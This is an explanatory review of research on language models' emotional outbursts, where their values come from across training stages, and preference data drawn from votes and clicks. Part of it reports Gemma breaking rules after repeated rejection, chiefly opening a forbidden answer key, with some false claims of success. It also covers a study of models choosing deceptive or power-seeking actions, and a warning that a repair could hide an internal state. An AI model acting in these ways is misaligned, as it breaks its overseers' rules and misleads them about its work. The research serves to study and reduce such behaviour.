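They then turned these calmer conversations into training data by keeping replies that scored 0 or 1, deleting the encouragement, and pairing each reply with a frustrated one to the same puzzle at the same turn. After one pass of DPO on 280 pairs, the average share of responses scoring 5 or more fell from 35% to 0.3%. The pairs contained only number puzzles, and two thirds of the rejected replies scored just 3, yet the improvement extended to factual questions, WildChat requests and hostile users. Scores on tests of mathematics, reasoning and emotional understanding did not fall.

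Imitation training on 650 calm replies failed to make Gemma calmer. A second version, with replies in the voice of an enthusiastic teacher, made it slightly more emotional. Both made its answers much longer, from an average of 447 words to 836 and 1,074 in one test. Soligo and colleagues suggest that wordier answers leave more room for emotion. Longer answers would also tend to score as more emotional, because the judge rates the worst line of a response and a long response has more lines. DPO had the advantage of training on pairs, which showed the model what to avoid as well as what to write.

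The repair is better at preventing spirals than at ending them. When Soligo and colleagues started the repaired model partway through an extremely distressed reply, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more, which was better than the original Gemma and about the same as the base model. One would expect this if preference training mainly reweights what a model already does, since the training made distressed replies rare without making them a less natural continuation of distressed text.

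### The state or its expression?

The repaired model might have lost whatever internal state produced the distress, or it might only have stopped writing about it. Soligo and colleagues give two reasons to think the change affected more than the model's wording.

Training only some of the model's layers suggests that DPO does more than suppress certain words. Training only layers 30 to 35 worked almost as well as training all of them, while training the last 20 layers did little. If DPO merely suppressed words, changing the last layers might have been enough, because that is where the model settles on its next token.

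The other is an internal measurement. At intermediate layers, they converted the activations into scores for possible next tokens, as though the model had to answer at that point. They grouped about 1,200 emotion words by Ekman's six emotions, averaged the scores in each group, and compared the averages with those from ordinary conversations. In one frustrated conversation, the original Gemma's anger score averaged 0.6 standard deviations above normal by the end of the first turn, and sadness later replaced anger. On the same text, neither score rose above 0.2 in the repaired model.

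Both models were given the same text, so calmer replies cannot explain the repaired model's lower score. But the measurement tracks how far a model leans towards emotion words, and DPO had trained the repaired model away from replies containing them. If its middle layers had learned only to suppress words like "frustrated", its score would fall even if the rest of its response to failure stayed the same. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that hidden emotions are hard to detect when the only independent check is the sentiment of the text. They would prefer developers to prevent the instability earlier in training, and warn that in more capable models a repair like theirs could hide a state that still affects behaviour.

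Jhaveri and colleagues argue that if a few hundred training pairs can remove a model's emotional language, that language can easily be separated from the tendencies it would indicate in a person. They see this as a reason to distrust it, and propose giving the original and retrained models the same conversation and comparing how the two behave.

### Does frustration change what Gemma does?

Jhaveri and colleagues' rejection experiment gives some idea of which behaviours to check. Gemma broke rules more often after seven rejections, and nearly all of the increase came from opening a forbidden answer key, which it did in a share of cases that was 38 percentage points higher. Falsely claiming success, agreeing with a false statement and quitting contributed little.

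An answer key is particularly useful to a model that has just been told seven times that it is wrong. The comparison conversations had neutral replies, which gave the model less reason to look up the answer. Gemma could therefore have opened the key because it needed a new source of information, not because of frustration. A fairer comparison would give the model the same information about its failures in ways that produce more or less frustration.

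The internal probes predicted which conversations would end in rule-breaking, but the frustration scores that a judge gave Gemma's text did not. On impossible puzzles, the judge's scores rose substantially, while the frustration probe showed no significant change. After an unrelated question about a refrigerator, the judge's scores fell almost to zero, but Gemma still reported more negative feelings on a questionnaire. Rejection did not make Gemma worse at correcting arithmetic errors. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that they are studying a family of related states and describe their tests as only partly passed.

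They then retrained Gemma in several ways. One version learned from 6,000 of its own correct solutions to school mathematics problems, narrated in a calm tone, and 1,500 examples of finding and fixing a planted mistake. After this training, judged frustration rose 1.78 points less, on a 10-point scale, when the model's answers were rejected. A neutral tone worked about as well, so the calm wording probably wasn't the main reason. Surprisingly, this imitation training worked when Soligo and colleagues' did not. Theirs used replies to rejected answers instead of solved problems, which might explain the difference, but nobody has compared the two directly.

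To compare the retrained versions on identical conversations, Jhaveri and colleagues had each one continue the original Gemma's rejected attempts. The version trained with neutral narration broke the rules in 48% of cases, compared with 65% for the original, and its readings for frustration and desperation were lower, so the training had changed more than the model's tone. But it also broke fewer rules after neutral conversations, so most of the improvement was unrelated to rejection.

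Only two methods clearly reduced the extra rule-breaking that rejection caused. One trained Gemma towards a joyful character, and the other trained it on invented documents that present failed attempts as a normal part of long projects. Both also made Gemma worse at repairing mistakes. Perhaps a model that reacts less to being told it is wrong is also less inclined to look for the mistake. These results come from a single model, and Jhaveri and colleagues trained most versions of it only once, so more runs could change how the methods compare.

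### Too little emotion on request

Gemma wrote emotional text that nobody had asked for. Other post-trained models have the opposite problem when a user does want strong feeling. Kim and Khalid (2026), in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, measured how far a model moves when someone asks it to be more pleasant or more excited. They requested levels of valence and arousal between −1 and 1, and used a separate model trained on human ratings to estimate what the replies achieved. The *gain* is the slope of the line relating the two:

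gain = change in achieved emotion / change in requested emotion

A model that followed every request exactly would have a gain of 1. After further training with DPO to match requested emotions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a gain of 0.26 for valence and 0.13 for arousal. A request for the most positive tone possible produced an average valence of about 0.19. The model usually moved in the right direction, and the correlation between requested and achieved valence was 0.94, so measuring only correlation would not have shown that the shifts were too small.

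Kim and Khalid trace it to how they built the DPO pairs. Llama wrote several candidate replies to each request, and the one closest to the target valence became the preferred reply. But nearly all the candidates were mild, and the most extreme one for each prompt averaged only about 0.22 in valence, in either direction. If the target is 1 and the candidates reach 0.1 and 0.2, DPO trains the model to prefer the reply at 0.2.

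Training that asked for extreme emotions more often and drew more varied candidates raised the valence gain to 0.40. In response to a headline about hope for autism research, the new version wrote that it was "thrilled", while the earlier one had called the news "a very encouraging development". The same method gave Qwen3-8B a gain of 0.44. Llama's arousal gain barely changed and varied a lot between training runs, and its candidates still rarely expressed excitement.

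These figures may exaggerate the shortfall. The models that estimated emotion were trained on EmoBank, a collection of mostly neutral text, and may score extreme writing too moderately. Without scores for writing by people asked to sound very excited, we don't know whether a gain of 1 is achievable on this scale. Kim and Khalid also did not ask human readers how intense the replies seemed. And since the candidates came from a model that had already been post-trained, we can't tell whether pretraining or post-training made it show so little excitement.

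The explanation does fit the Gemma repair. Gemma already wrote both calm and despairing replies to the same puzzle, so Soligo and colleagues could pair them, and 280 examples were enough to make the model favour the calm ones. Llama hardly ever wrote an ecstatic reply, so Kim and Khalid had few to reward.

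## Which values come from pretraining text and which from later training?

Gemma's base model could already continue an unhappy reply in the same tone, but post-training made this more frequent. Researchers have investigated where other traits come from, including political opinions, errors of judgement, sympathy for particular countries and willingness to refuse a request.

Methods for tracing a model's values to its training vary in strength. A correlational study checks whether the opinions in a corpus match those of a model, but a match can have other causes. Testing a model before and after a stage of training shows when a trait changed, though not which text changed it. The strongest method is to change the text, train again and compare the two models. If everything else was kept the same, any difference between them is due to the text or to chance.

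### Do models agree with their training data?

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied three open models, OLMo 2, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They drew random samples of 200,000 to 300,000 documents from each pretraining corpus and had another model, Llama 3.1 70B, label each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In Dolma, OLMo 2's main corpus, it labelled 4.2% of documents left-leaning and 1.5% right-leaning. The other pretraining corpora had between 2.3 and 3.1 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. OLMo 2's imitation training used about 12 left-leaning examples for each right-leaning one, but less than 2% of all its examples were political.

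The samples are large enough, since a separate sample of 100,000 documents from Dolma gave almost the same shares. The classifier's errors are a bigger concern. On news articles labelled by experts, it correctly identified 66% of both the left-leaning and the right-leaning articles, but it also labelled 14.1% of neutral articles left-leaning and 5.5% right-leaning. That is a ratio of 2.6 to 1, close to the 2.8 to 1 ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents it found in Dolma. Most of Dolma is neutral, so even a much lower error rate on ordinary web pages could produce a large part of the apparent imbalance.

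Ceron and colleagues also checked the imbalance without this classifier. They counted documents from American news outlets with known leanings, and corrected for the fact that most of those outlets lean left. After the correction, left-leaning outlets supplied 59.3% of the total in Dolma. This supports the direction of the imbalance but suggests a ratio nearer to 1.5 to 1, at least for news.

To measure the models' own opinions, they used 239 statements from European voting advice websites, such as one in favour of free childcare for all parents at least three days a week. They reworded each statement and the instructions, and collected 2,160 answers per statement. The stance of a model on a statement is

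stance = (times it agreed − times it disagreed) / (times it agreed + times it disagreed)

A model that agreed 1,620 times and disagreed 540 times would have a stance of 0.5. Ceron and colleagues grouped the statements into eight policy issues and calculated a similar score for the documents, based on how many supported and how many opposed each policy. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.87.

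Each correlation is imprecise because it rests on only eight points. With eight independent issues, a correlation of 0.87 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.43 to 0.98. Dolma's scores also correlate at 0.99 with those of the other two models' corpora, so a model would match a corpus it wasn't trained on about as well as its own. The study therefore can't show that training on a particular corpus caused a model to match it, and Ceron and colleagues say that their correlation does not establish cause.

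OLMo 2 showed the same general pattern of opinions before and after post-training. The base model's stances were weak because its answers were inconsistent. Post-training made the stances stronger but mostly didn't change which side the model took. This suggests that the opinions were already there before post-training, which may have reinforced them as well as making the model better at answering questions.

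Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, compared models with both the public and corpora. The public's views came from a survey on 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty, with at least 1,500 respondents per case. For each case, the researchers searched five corpora for documents containing chosen keywords. The search for a case about lethal injection found 206 documents in Dolma. Llama 3 70B then rated how strongly each document supported the Court's decision, from 1 to 5. On a sample of 80 documents, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with human ratings.

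Two post-trained versions of the first OLMo model had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with Dolma, their pretraining corpus. Neither correlated significantly with the survey respondents, whether Democrats, Republicans or the whole sample. Xu and colleagues found that the gap between the corpus and survey correlations was larger than chance would explain for OLMo, but not for Llama 3 70B. Llama 3 70B had correlations of 0.53 with the nearest public equivalent of its corpus and 0.48 with Democrats, which are too close to tell which it resembles more.

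This difference from the public makes sense, since people who write online aren't typical of it. But GPT-4o also matched the open corpora better than it matched the public, and OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the match may reflect what web corpora have in common. In both studies, a Llama model judged the documents. If it tends to read its own opinions into ambiguous documents, and other models share those opinions, the corpora and the models would appear to agree more than they do.

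Some governments control the media much more tightly than others, so researchers can compare how governments affect training data. Waight, Yang and colleagues compared 37 countries that each have one dominant language in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026). For countries with little press freedom, models gave answers more favourable to the government in the country's own language than in English, while for countries with a free press there was little difference.

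Waight and colleagues then studied China in detail and found that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open web corpus, shared distinctive wording with media that the state scripts or curates. This is 1.64% of the corpus's Chinese documents, about 41 times the share that matched Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Commercial models given the first half of distinctive phrases from state media completed 3% to 10% of them correctly, at least as often as they completed phrases from the general web. Nine human judges compared answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English without knowing which answer was which. They found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of cases.

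These results make it very likely that commercial models have trained on state media, but they don't show how much of the favourable tone came from that media. People in a country with little press freedom may censor themselves online or sincerely support the government, and either would affect the rest of the text in their language. Developers may also put less effort into post-training for some languages.

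### What changes between one stage and the next?

In *cross-tuning*, researchers take two base models and train each on both models' instruction data (example requests and answers to imitate). *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) used this design to study cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. For instance, a model with the framing effect might prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two rates are equivalent.

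Itzhak and colleagues measured 32 biases, each by comparing a model's answers to a neutral question and to a version designed to trigger the bias. One question asks how much of a budget to allocate, and the biased version first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%. If the mention of 74% raises the answer, the model has an anchoring bias. Scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias and a negative score means the answer shifted the opposite way. They trained OLMo-7B and T5-11B, an older Google model, on both sets of instruction data, and repeated each training run three times with different random starting conditions.

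Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data. For example, OLMo trained on T5's instruction data was less similar to T5 trained on that data than would be expected if instruction data determined the biases. Repeating the training changed the scores only slightly. The same pattern held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained on two shared datasets.

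This is good evidence that the base model matters, but "pretraining" here covers more than text. OLMo and T5 also differ in size, internal design and the prediction task they learned, any of which could affect how a model responds to a misleading question. Itzhak and colleagues also trained the models with a method that leaves most of their weights unchanged, which might limit how much instruction data could change their behaviour. But the Llama and Mistral versions had full training, so this limitation probably doesn't explain the main result.

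Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reach almost the opposite conclusion about geopolitical bias. They compared seven base models, from four Chinese developers, two American and one French, with their post-trained versions. They wrote short scenarios with blanks for two countries. In one, an aircraft from the first country enters the second's airspace, and the second shoots it down, killing the crew. The model has to say which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which acted less justifiably. They also swapped the countries, and kept only the 31 scenarios in which models usually answered the two questions consistently.

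They scored the answers in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds that the model favours China over the other country. A score of 0 is neutral. The Chinese models had these scores in English:

| Model | Developer | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 9B | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

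Qwen went from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour, and was the only Chinese model that ended up clearly favouring China. The three Western models all moved against China. Overall, six of the seven models moved in the direction one might expect from their developer's country. This pattern is only suggestive, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 12.5% of the time, and GLM's base model behaved so differently from the other six that it may already have had some instruction training.

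The change in Qwen is too large to be due to chance, and Qwen's base model gave nearly all its probability to the two permitted answers, so the base model was responding to the question. The effect on Qwen's ordinary answers is less clear. When Bladon and Bent prompted Qwen to explain its reasoning before choosing, its answers favoured China about as often as the other country. Its probabilities still leaned towards China, but much less than before, with a score of +0.84.

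Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a base model might also have a preference that this test fails to bring out. Their scenarios leave out Taiwan, Xinjiang and other subjects on which people often take sides in writing, so a base model that is neutral about an invented aircraft incident may still have a strong preference about Taiwan.

Their results are also weak evidence that pretraining text has an influence. All seven base models were between 0.06 and 0.81 points more favourable to China when the scenarios were in Chinese. If language made no difference, all seven would shift in the same direction only about 1.6% of the time. The shift is what we would expect if Chinese-language text is more favourable to China, as Waight and colleagues argue, but Claude translated the scenarios and may have changed their tone. The shift wasn't reliably larger in post-trained models than in base models.

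Bladon and Bent couldn't tell which part of post-training changed the models, because developers rarely release intermediate versions. They also couldn't tell whether Alibaba intended the change or it was a side effect of training for something else.

Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, tested the 7B Instruct version of Olmo 3 after each stage of training. They used questions that bring two values into conflict, and ranked 265 values by how strongly the model's answers favoured them. Values connected with safety, such as sensitivity to trauma and suitability for a user's age, rose during imitation training and fell during DPO. The final stage, reinforcement learning, changed little, perhaps because it rewarded correct answers to checkable problems. Comparing only the base and finished models would have missed this rise and fall.

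Sun and colleagues could also predict the changes during DPO without doing the training. For each pair, they subtracted the model's activations on the rejected answer from those on the preferred answer. They then compared the average difference with a direction for each value:

predicted change in a value = average (preferred − rejected) · direction for that value

The dot product multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. If the average difference is (−2, 1) and the direction for caution is (1, 0), the predicted change is −2, so caution should fall relative to values with a higher prediction. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741.

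However, most of the change came from Olmo refusing fewer requests after DPO. A refusal can express respect for privacy, the law or a child's age, so the scores for all of these values fall when a model refuses less. The method may therefore have predicted one change that affected many scores, rather than many separate changes.

Sun and colleagues also swapped the preferred and rejected answers in part of the DPO data. Values associated with refusal then rose, which is much stronger evidence that the pairs caused the change. In another dataset, the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones, but training on it still made Olmo less safe, apparently because Olmo's own answers had been safer than both.

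### Why different traits can have different origins

These findings are easier to reconcile if we think of a preference in log-odds. For two answers A and B, the earlier formula for reinforcement learning and DPO then becomes

new log-odds of A = old log-odds of A + (reward of A − reward of B)/β

Suppose post-training adds 3 to a model's log-odds of preferring A over B. An undecided base model, with log-odds of 0, would then prefer A by about 20 to 1. A base model that preferred B by 400 to 1 would still prefer B by about 20 to 1. Post-training can therefore create a strong preference where pretraining left the model undecided, but have little visible effect where the pretraining text was one-sided.

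The web contains many arguments about welfare and the environment, so base models may already have fairly settled leanings on these topics. It has much less text about which of two countries was right in an invented incident. Web text also seldom shows an assistant declining a request, but developers directly train models to decline some. A trait like refusal could easily rise in one training stage and fall in the next.

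The studies also measure different things. Bladon and Bent measure how much a model changes after pretraining, while cross-tuning tests why two finished models differ. Suppose two base models have log-odds of 0 and 1 for some biased answer, and the same instruction data adds 2 to each, so they finish at 2 and 3. Post-training accounts for most of the bias in each model, but the difference between them comes entirely from pretraining. Studies that credit different stages can therefore both be right.

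Itzhak and colleagues' figures partly fit this reading. Across three biases, the base models scored between −0.03 and 0.09 before the original instruction training, and the finished models scored between −0.32 and 0.53. Most of the bias therefore appeared during instruction training, even though the base model had more influence on the overall pattern. Simply adding the effects of the two stages doesn't explain this, since the base models started with nearly the same scores. Perhaps they had learned different things that only affected their answers once they could follow instructions.

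The two terms in the formula aren't fully independent either, because the reward can carry biases from pretraining, as Christian and colleagues found for reward models.

### What happens when researchers change the text?

Pretraining a large model many times is expensive, so researchers often train an existing model on additional text and compare it with the original. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2023) used this method to study the tendency to favour one's own group and dislike other groups.

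The researchers first had 56 models complete sentences beginning "We are" and "They are", and used a classifier to label each sentence positive, neutral or negative. Across the models, the odds of a positive sentence were 1.93 times as high after "We are" as after "They are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 2.15 times as high after "They are" as after "We are". In human-written sentences from four web corpora, both ratios were about 1.7. Most models did not differ significantly from the human average.

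The measure is fairly crude because, on the web, "We are" often introduces a company trying to attract customers, and "They are" may refer to objects such as shoes. The next experiment is less open to this objection because it compares the same models before and after a change in their training text.

Hu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ on Twitter posts by American Republicans and Democrats. After this training, the ratio for positive sentences rose from 1.86 to 4.6, and the ratio for negative ones rose from 1.82 to 6.5. The general GPT-2 wrote that "they" were capable of acting as an agent of change, whereas the Republican version wrote that they were "the evil Democrats who have failed America".

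They then trained the smallest GPT-2 on edited versions of the posts. Removing half the positive "We are" sentences, half the negative "They are" sentences, or half of both reduced the bias only slightly. Removing all of both brought it down to roughly the original model's level or lower. So these sentences caused most of the increase, and half of them were still enough to produce it. Substantially reducing such a bias by filtering a corpus might therefore require removing nearly all the relevant sentences.

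Training on a text can also change a model's political answers even if the text expresses no political opinion. In one small experiment, GPT-4o-mini rewrote 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace to sound like Donald Trump's tweets. A model that rated the political leaning of the rewritten excerpts labelled almost all of them neutral, and more of the rest left-wing than right-wing. Training GPT-4.1 on them still made its answers to a political questionnaire significantly more authoritarian than those of the original model or a version trained on Wallace's own words. Training on an equal mix of rewritten and original excerpts produced a smaller shift.

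The persona account explains this result well. A person who writes about beetles in the style of those tweets is more likely than most to share the tweets' author's politics, so training on the style makes such a character more likely. Alternatively, GPT-4o-mini may have passed on its own bias through the rewriting, and rewriting with another developer's model would help test this. In either case, a corpus survey like the one by Ceron and colleagues would have counted the excerpts as neutral and missed their effect.

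Waight and colleagues used the same approach to test whether state media could cause the favourable tone they had found. They gave Llama 2 13B additional pretraining on Chinese state-coordinated media and asked it political questions in Chinese. After 6,400 documents, its answer was more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time (50% would mean no difference). The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with writing systems similar to Chinese.

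This evidence, together with commercial models' ability to complete state-media phrases, makes it quite plausible that state media has a causal effect on those models. The size of the effect remains uncertain because the additional documents were concentrated at the end of pretraining, while commercial models are trained on state media mixed in with trillions of other tokens and then go through post-training. The partisan Twitter experiment has the same limitation.

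Changing the pretraining itself avoids this problem. Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to imitate text such as offensive comments, private information and bad code, and developers then try to train the habit away. In an early example, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared five ways of using preference scores during pretraining, aimed at making models produce less of this text.

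The best method was *conditional training*, in which the model learns to predict each piece of text given its score. The model still sees offensive comments, but learns that they go with low scores. The user or developer can then ask it for text with a high score. This reduced undesirable content by up to a factor of ten without making the models less capable at other tasks. It also worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by training on feedback. The result suggests that the stage at which a model learns about a preference can matter, as well as what it learns.

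*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to pretraining text about AI. The web contains many stories and essays in which AI systems deceive people or seize power. A model that learns from them how AI systems usually behave might act the same way when it plays an AI assistant. To test this, Tice and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the amount of text about good and bad AI behaviour in the training data.

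The models then answered 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. One action was acceptable, and the other would help the model achieve a goal but involved something like deceiving the user or gaining power. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made models choose the bad action more often, and removing most discussion of AI made them choose it less often. Adding model-written documents about well-behaved AI had the largest effect, reducing the rate of bad choices from 45% to 9%. Post-training made these differences smaller but did not remove them.

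Since the models differed only in their text about AI, this is the most direct evidence in these studies that pretraining text can cause a value-like trait. It is weaker evidence of how the models would behave outside the test. The added documents described how an AI should act in situations similar to those in the questions, so the models may have learned how to answer such questions. Long stories about good AI characters, which contain fewer direct descriptions of how to act, worked less well. Choosing between two described actions is also much easier than behaving well through a long task where nobody points out the choice.

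Developers may not need to filter out the bad examples. In follow-up runs, adding the positive documents to an unfiltered corpus worked at least as well as adding them to a filtered one. Keeping the bad examples would help developers, because a model trained without any text about AI misbehaviour would be less useful for research on preventing it.

The experiment doesn't show that the documents had to come during pretraining. To test that, researchers could take a model with ordinary pretraining, train it on the same documents afterwards, and see whether the effect survives post-training equally well. Korbak and colleagues' comparison of early and late feedback suggests it might not, but they studied how often models write undesirable text, not how they behave as assistants.

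## What do models learn from votes and clicks?

Websites already hold billions of small human judgements as votes, clicks and viewing times. OpenAI used Reddit votes to choose pages for GPT-2's corpus, and developers can also train a model directly to predict what people will vote for or click on. But a vote or click depends on when and where someone saw an item, as well as on what they thought of it.

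### How a vote becomes a training pair

Suppose two members reply to the passenger's complaint about the airline, one at noon and the other at three o'clock. The noon reply ends up with a score of 60 and the later one with 30. We can't conclude that readers preferred the noon reply, because it had three more hours to collect votes. If the scores were reversed, the later reply would have scored higher despite having less time, which is decent evidence that readers preferred it.

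Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues at Stanford used this rule to build the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. It has 385,000 pairs of replies from 18 Reddit forums, on subjects such as cooking, engineering and law. They left out pairs in which the earlier reply had the higher score, and took at most 50 comments from any post so that a few popular threads wouldn't dominate. A reward model trained partly on these pairs picked the preferred reply 72.8% of the time on test data.

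The time rule doesn't remove every unfair advantage. A later reply may have appeared just as the thread became popular. *VASTU* (2026), which also uses Reddit scores as a proxy for a community's approval, notes that a comment's rank and its place in the thread matter too. The Stanford researchers also warn that the preferred reply isn't necessarily the more factual one.

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) applied the time rule to short stories that Reddit users wrote in response to the same prompt. The longer story won in 65% of the pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training. A small reward model trained on pairs made without the time rule levelled off at 65% accuracy. When trained on pairs made with the rule but not balanced for length, it levelled off at 70% and strongly preferred longer stories. A larger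 model trained on the final pairs reached 78%.

These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because Fein and colleagues selected the test pairs by the same rules as the training pairs. They also ran a more independent check, in which a reward model ranked new stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. When 46 crowd workers compared the highest- and lowest-ranked stories for each prompt, they chose the highest-ranked story 57% of the time and the lowest-ranked 41% of the time. Reddit votes therefore contain some information about what other readers like, but much less than one might infer from an accuracy of 78%.

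### Pretraining on votes

Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic used votes on a larger scale in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They added a stage between ordinary pretraining and training on a small set of human comparisons. For this stage, they prepared 5.8 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments and 1.4 million pairs of Wikipedia passages. The Wikipedia pairs came from edits that undid suspected vandalism, and the restored passage counted as better than the one it replaced.

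They scored each Stack Exchange answer as

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, + 1 if the questioner accepted the answer

An accepted answer with 3 upvotes scores 3, the same as an unaccepted answer with 7 upvotes. Answers with 100 and 120 upvotes both score 7, so they can't form a pair.

This extra stage helped large models learn from a few hundred or a few thousand later comparisons. It worked better when the researchers replaced the rankings with labels. The model learned that "good" suits the higher-ranked answer better than "bad" does, and that "bad" suits the lower-ranked answer better than "good" does. With 500 later comparisons, training on labels raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points more than training on rankings did. Askell and colleagues suspected that a model that has learned one site's detailed ranking has to unlearn parts of it when people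 elsewhere rank things differently.

Votes also don't capture qualities that all answers on a site share. According to *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023), a model trained only on Stack Exchange upvotes could score an answer grounded in relevant evidence below an irrelevant answer to a related question. This would make sense if the training pairs contained only answers to the same question, because both answers would usually be relevant and the model would learn little about relevance from comparing them.

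In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. They compared random replies by net votes, apparently without any rule about when the replies were posted. With more data, the models became better at spotting planted errors and off-topic answers. The largest model also became better at recognising correct answers in mathematics and code. But more data did not make any of the models better at predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

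Length seems to be part of the reason. Early in training, a model correctly picked the preferred reply in 82% of the forum pairs where people preferred the longer one, but in only 57% of those where they preferred the shorter one. It relied less on length as training continued, which would make it agree less with judges who like long answers. A model may therefore learn more about competence than about taste from Stack Exchange votes.

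The choice of site also matters. Wang and colleagues trained the same model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites and tested how well it predicted people's choices between chatbot answers. It was right 62.8% of the time after training on Stack Exchange, 60.2% after Quora and 55.1% after Reddit, where chance would be 50%. Training only on Stack Exchange's mathematics board gave 62.9%, which led Wang and colleagues to conclude that human preferences transfer well between subjects. The Stanford researchers, however, warn that a model trained on one Reddit forum will do badly on an unrelated one. These findings may be compatible, because people who vote on mathematics answers probably reward clear and complete explanations, which chatbot users also like, whereas knowing what cooks value tells you little about which brake repair a mechanic would recommend.

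### What current preference sets take from forums

Votes seem to play a small part in the preference data for some general assistants. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists 260,000 pairs for Olmo 3's DPO stage. About half contrast a large model with a small one, as described earlier. A GPT model judged a similar number, and the remaining 10,000 are longer conversations. For the reasoning version, Ettinger and colleagues wanted pairs with a clear difference in ability, because further imitation of the large model's answers had made their model worse. Developers have less control over that difference in forum pairs, and neither reply was written in the style of an assistant.

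Researchers still use votes to study taste, which has no right answers. *PrefPalette* (2025) takes about 10,000 comment pairs from each of 680 Reddit forums, or 6.8 million in total. *SHP-2*, the successor to Stanford NLP's original dataset, adds data from Stack Exchange.

Some newer experiments use votes only to train the first of several models. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a judge with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of stories from LitBench. The judge agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They had it relabel other pairs and used those labels to train smaller judges. They then used the smaller judges to train models that write stories, and nobody had voted on these new stories.

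The smaller judges that agreed most with the large judge often trained worse writers. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on existing stories, but in seven of eight comparisons, judges that answered immediately trained writers that reached a higher rating. In one run with a reasoning judge, the writer's Elo score peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end of the measured period. These ratings come from the large judge, so we don't know whether human readers would have noticed the decline. Still, a model that predicts votes well on human stories may be unreliable once another model is trained to raise the scores it gives.

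### Clicks and position

Clicks are more common than votes, but people can only click on what they see. Suppose a help page displays items A and B 1,000 times each. A is in first place, where users always see it, and gets 50 clicks. B is in fifth place, where users see it 20% of the time, and gets 20 clicks. The raw click rates are 5% for A and 2% for B. But users saw B only about 200 times, and they clicked on it in about 10% of those cases.

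The standard correction, called *inverse propensity weighting*, divides each click by the probability that the user saw the item:

corrected click rate = (1 / N) × sum over all N displays of (click / P(seen at that position))

Here "click" is 1 if the user clicked and 0 otherwise. Each click on A counts once and each click on B counts five times:

A: 50 × 1 / 1,000 = 5%

B: 20 × 5 / 1,000 = 10%

A model would learn to prefer A if trained on the raw rates and B if trained on the corrected ones.

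Websites usually can't observe what users look at, but they can estimate it by moving items around at random. If the same items get 50 clicks per 1,000 displays in first place and 10 in fifth place, users presumably look at fifth place 20% as often as first. This assumes that position affects only whether people look. In 2005 Thorsten Joachims and colleagues tracked the eyes of people using Google and found that they favoured the top result even when the researchers had secretly swapped the first two. Some clicks on the top result may therefore reflect trust in the ranking, and correcting for how often people look at each position would not remove that effect.

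The correction also depends heavily on the estimate of how often users see each position. If users had seen fifth place 40% of the time, B's corrected rate would be 5%, the same as A's. Results are also noisier for positions that users rarely see. With the original estimate, B's corrected rate has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for A. At a position that users see 1% of the time, one accidental click would count as 100.

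Joachims proposed a simpler method in 2002, similar to the time rule for Reddit comments. If someone skips the first two search results and clicks on the third, the third counts as preferred to the two above it, because the person chose it despite its lower position. This method doesn't require an estimate of how often people see each position, but it ignores clicks on top results.

### When people copy earlier votes

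Most voters can see how others have voted. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested how much this affects ratings. They randomly gave new comments on a social news site an upvote, a downvote or no vote. The false upvote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. Users tended to correct the false downvotes. In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor (2013) calls this path dependence, meaning a comment's final rating depends partly on the order its votes arrive in.

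Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger ran a similar experiment on 93,019 Reddit posts, which Pacific Standard describes in *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit*. Every two minutes, their program picked a new post and upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone. They checked each post's score four days later. A single random vote had a large effect on the average final score.

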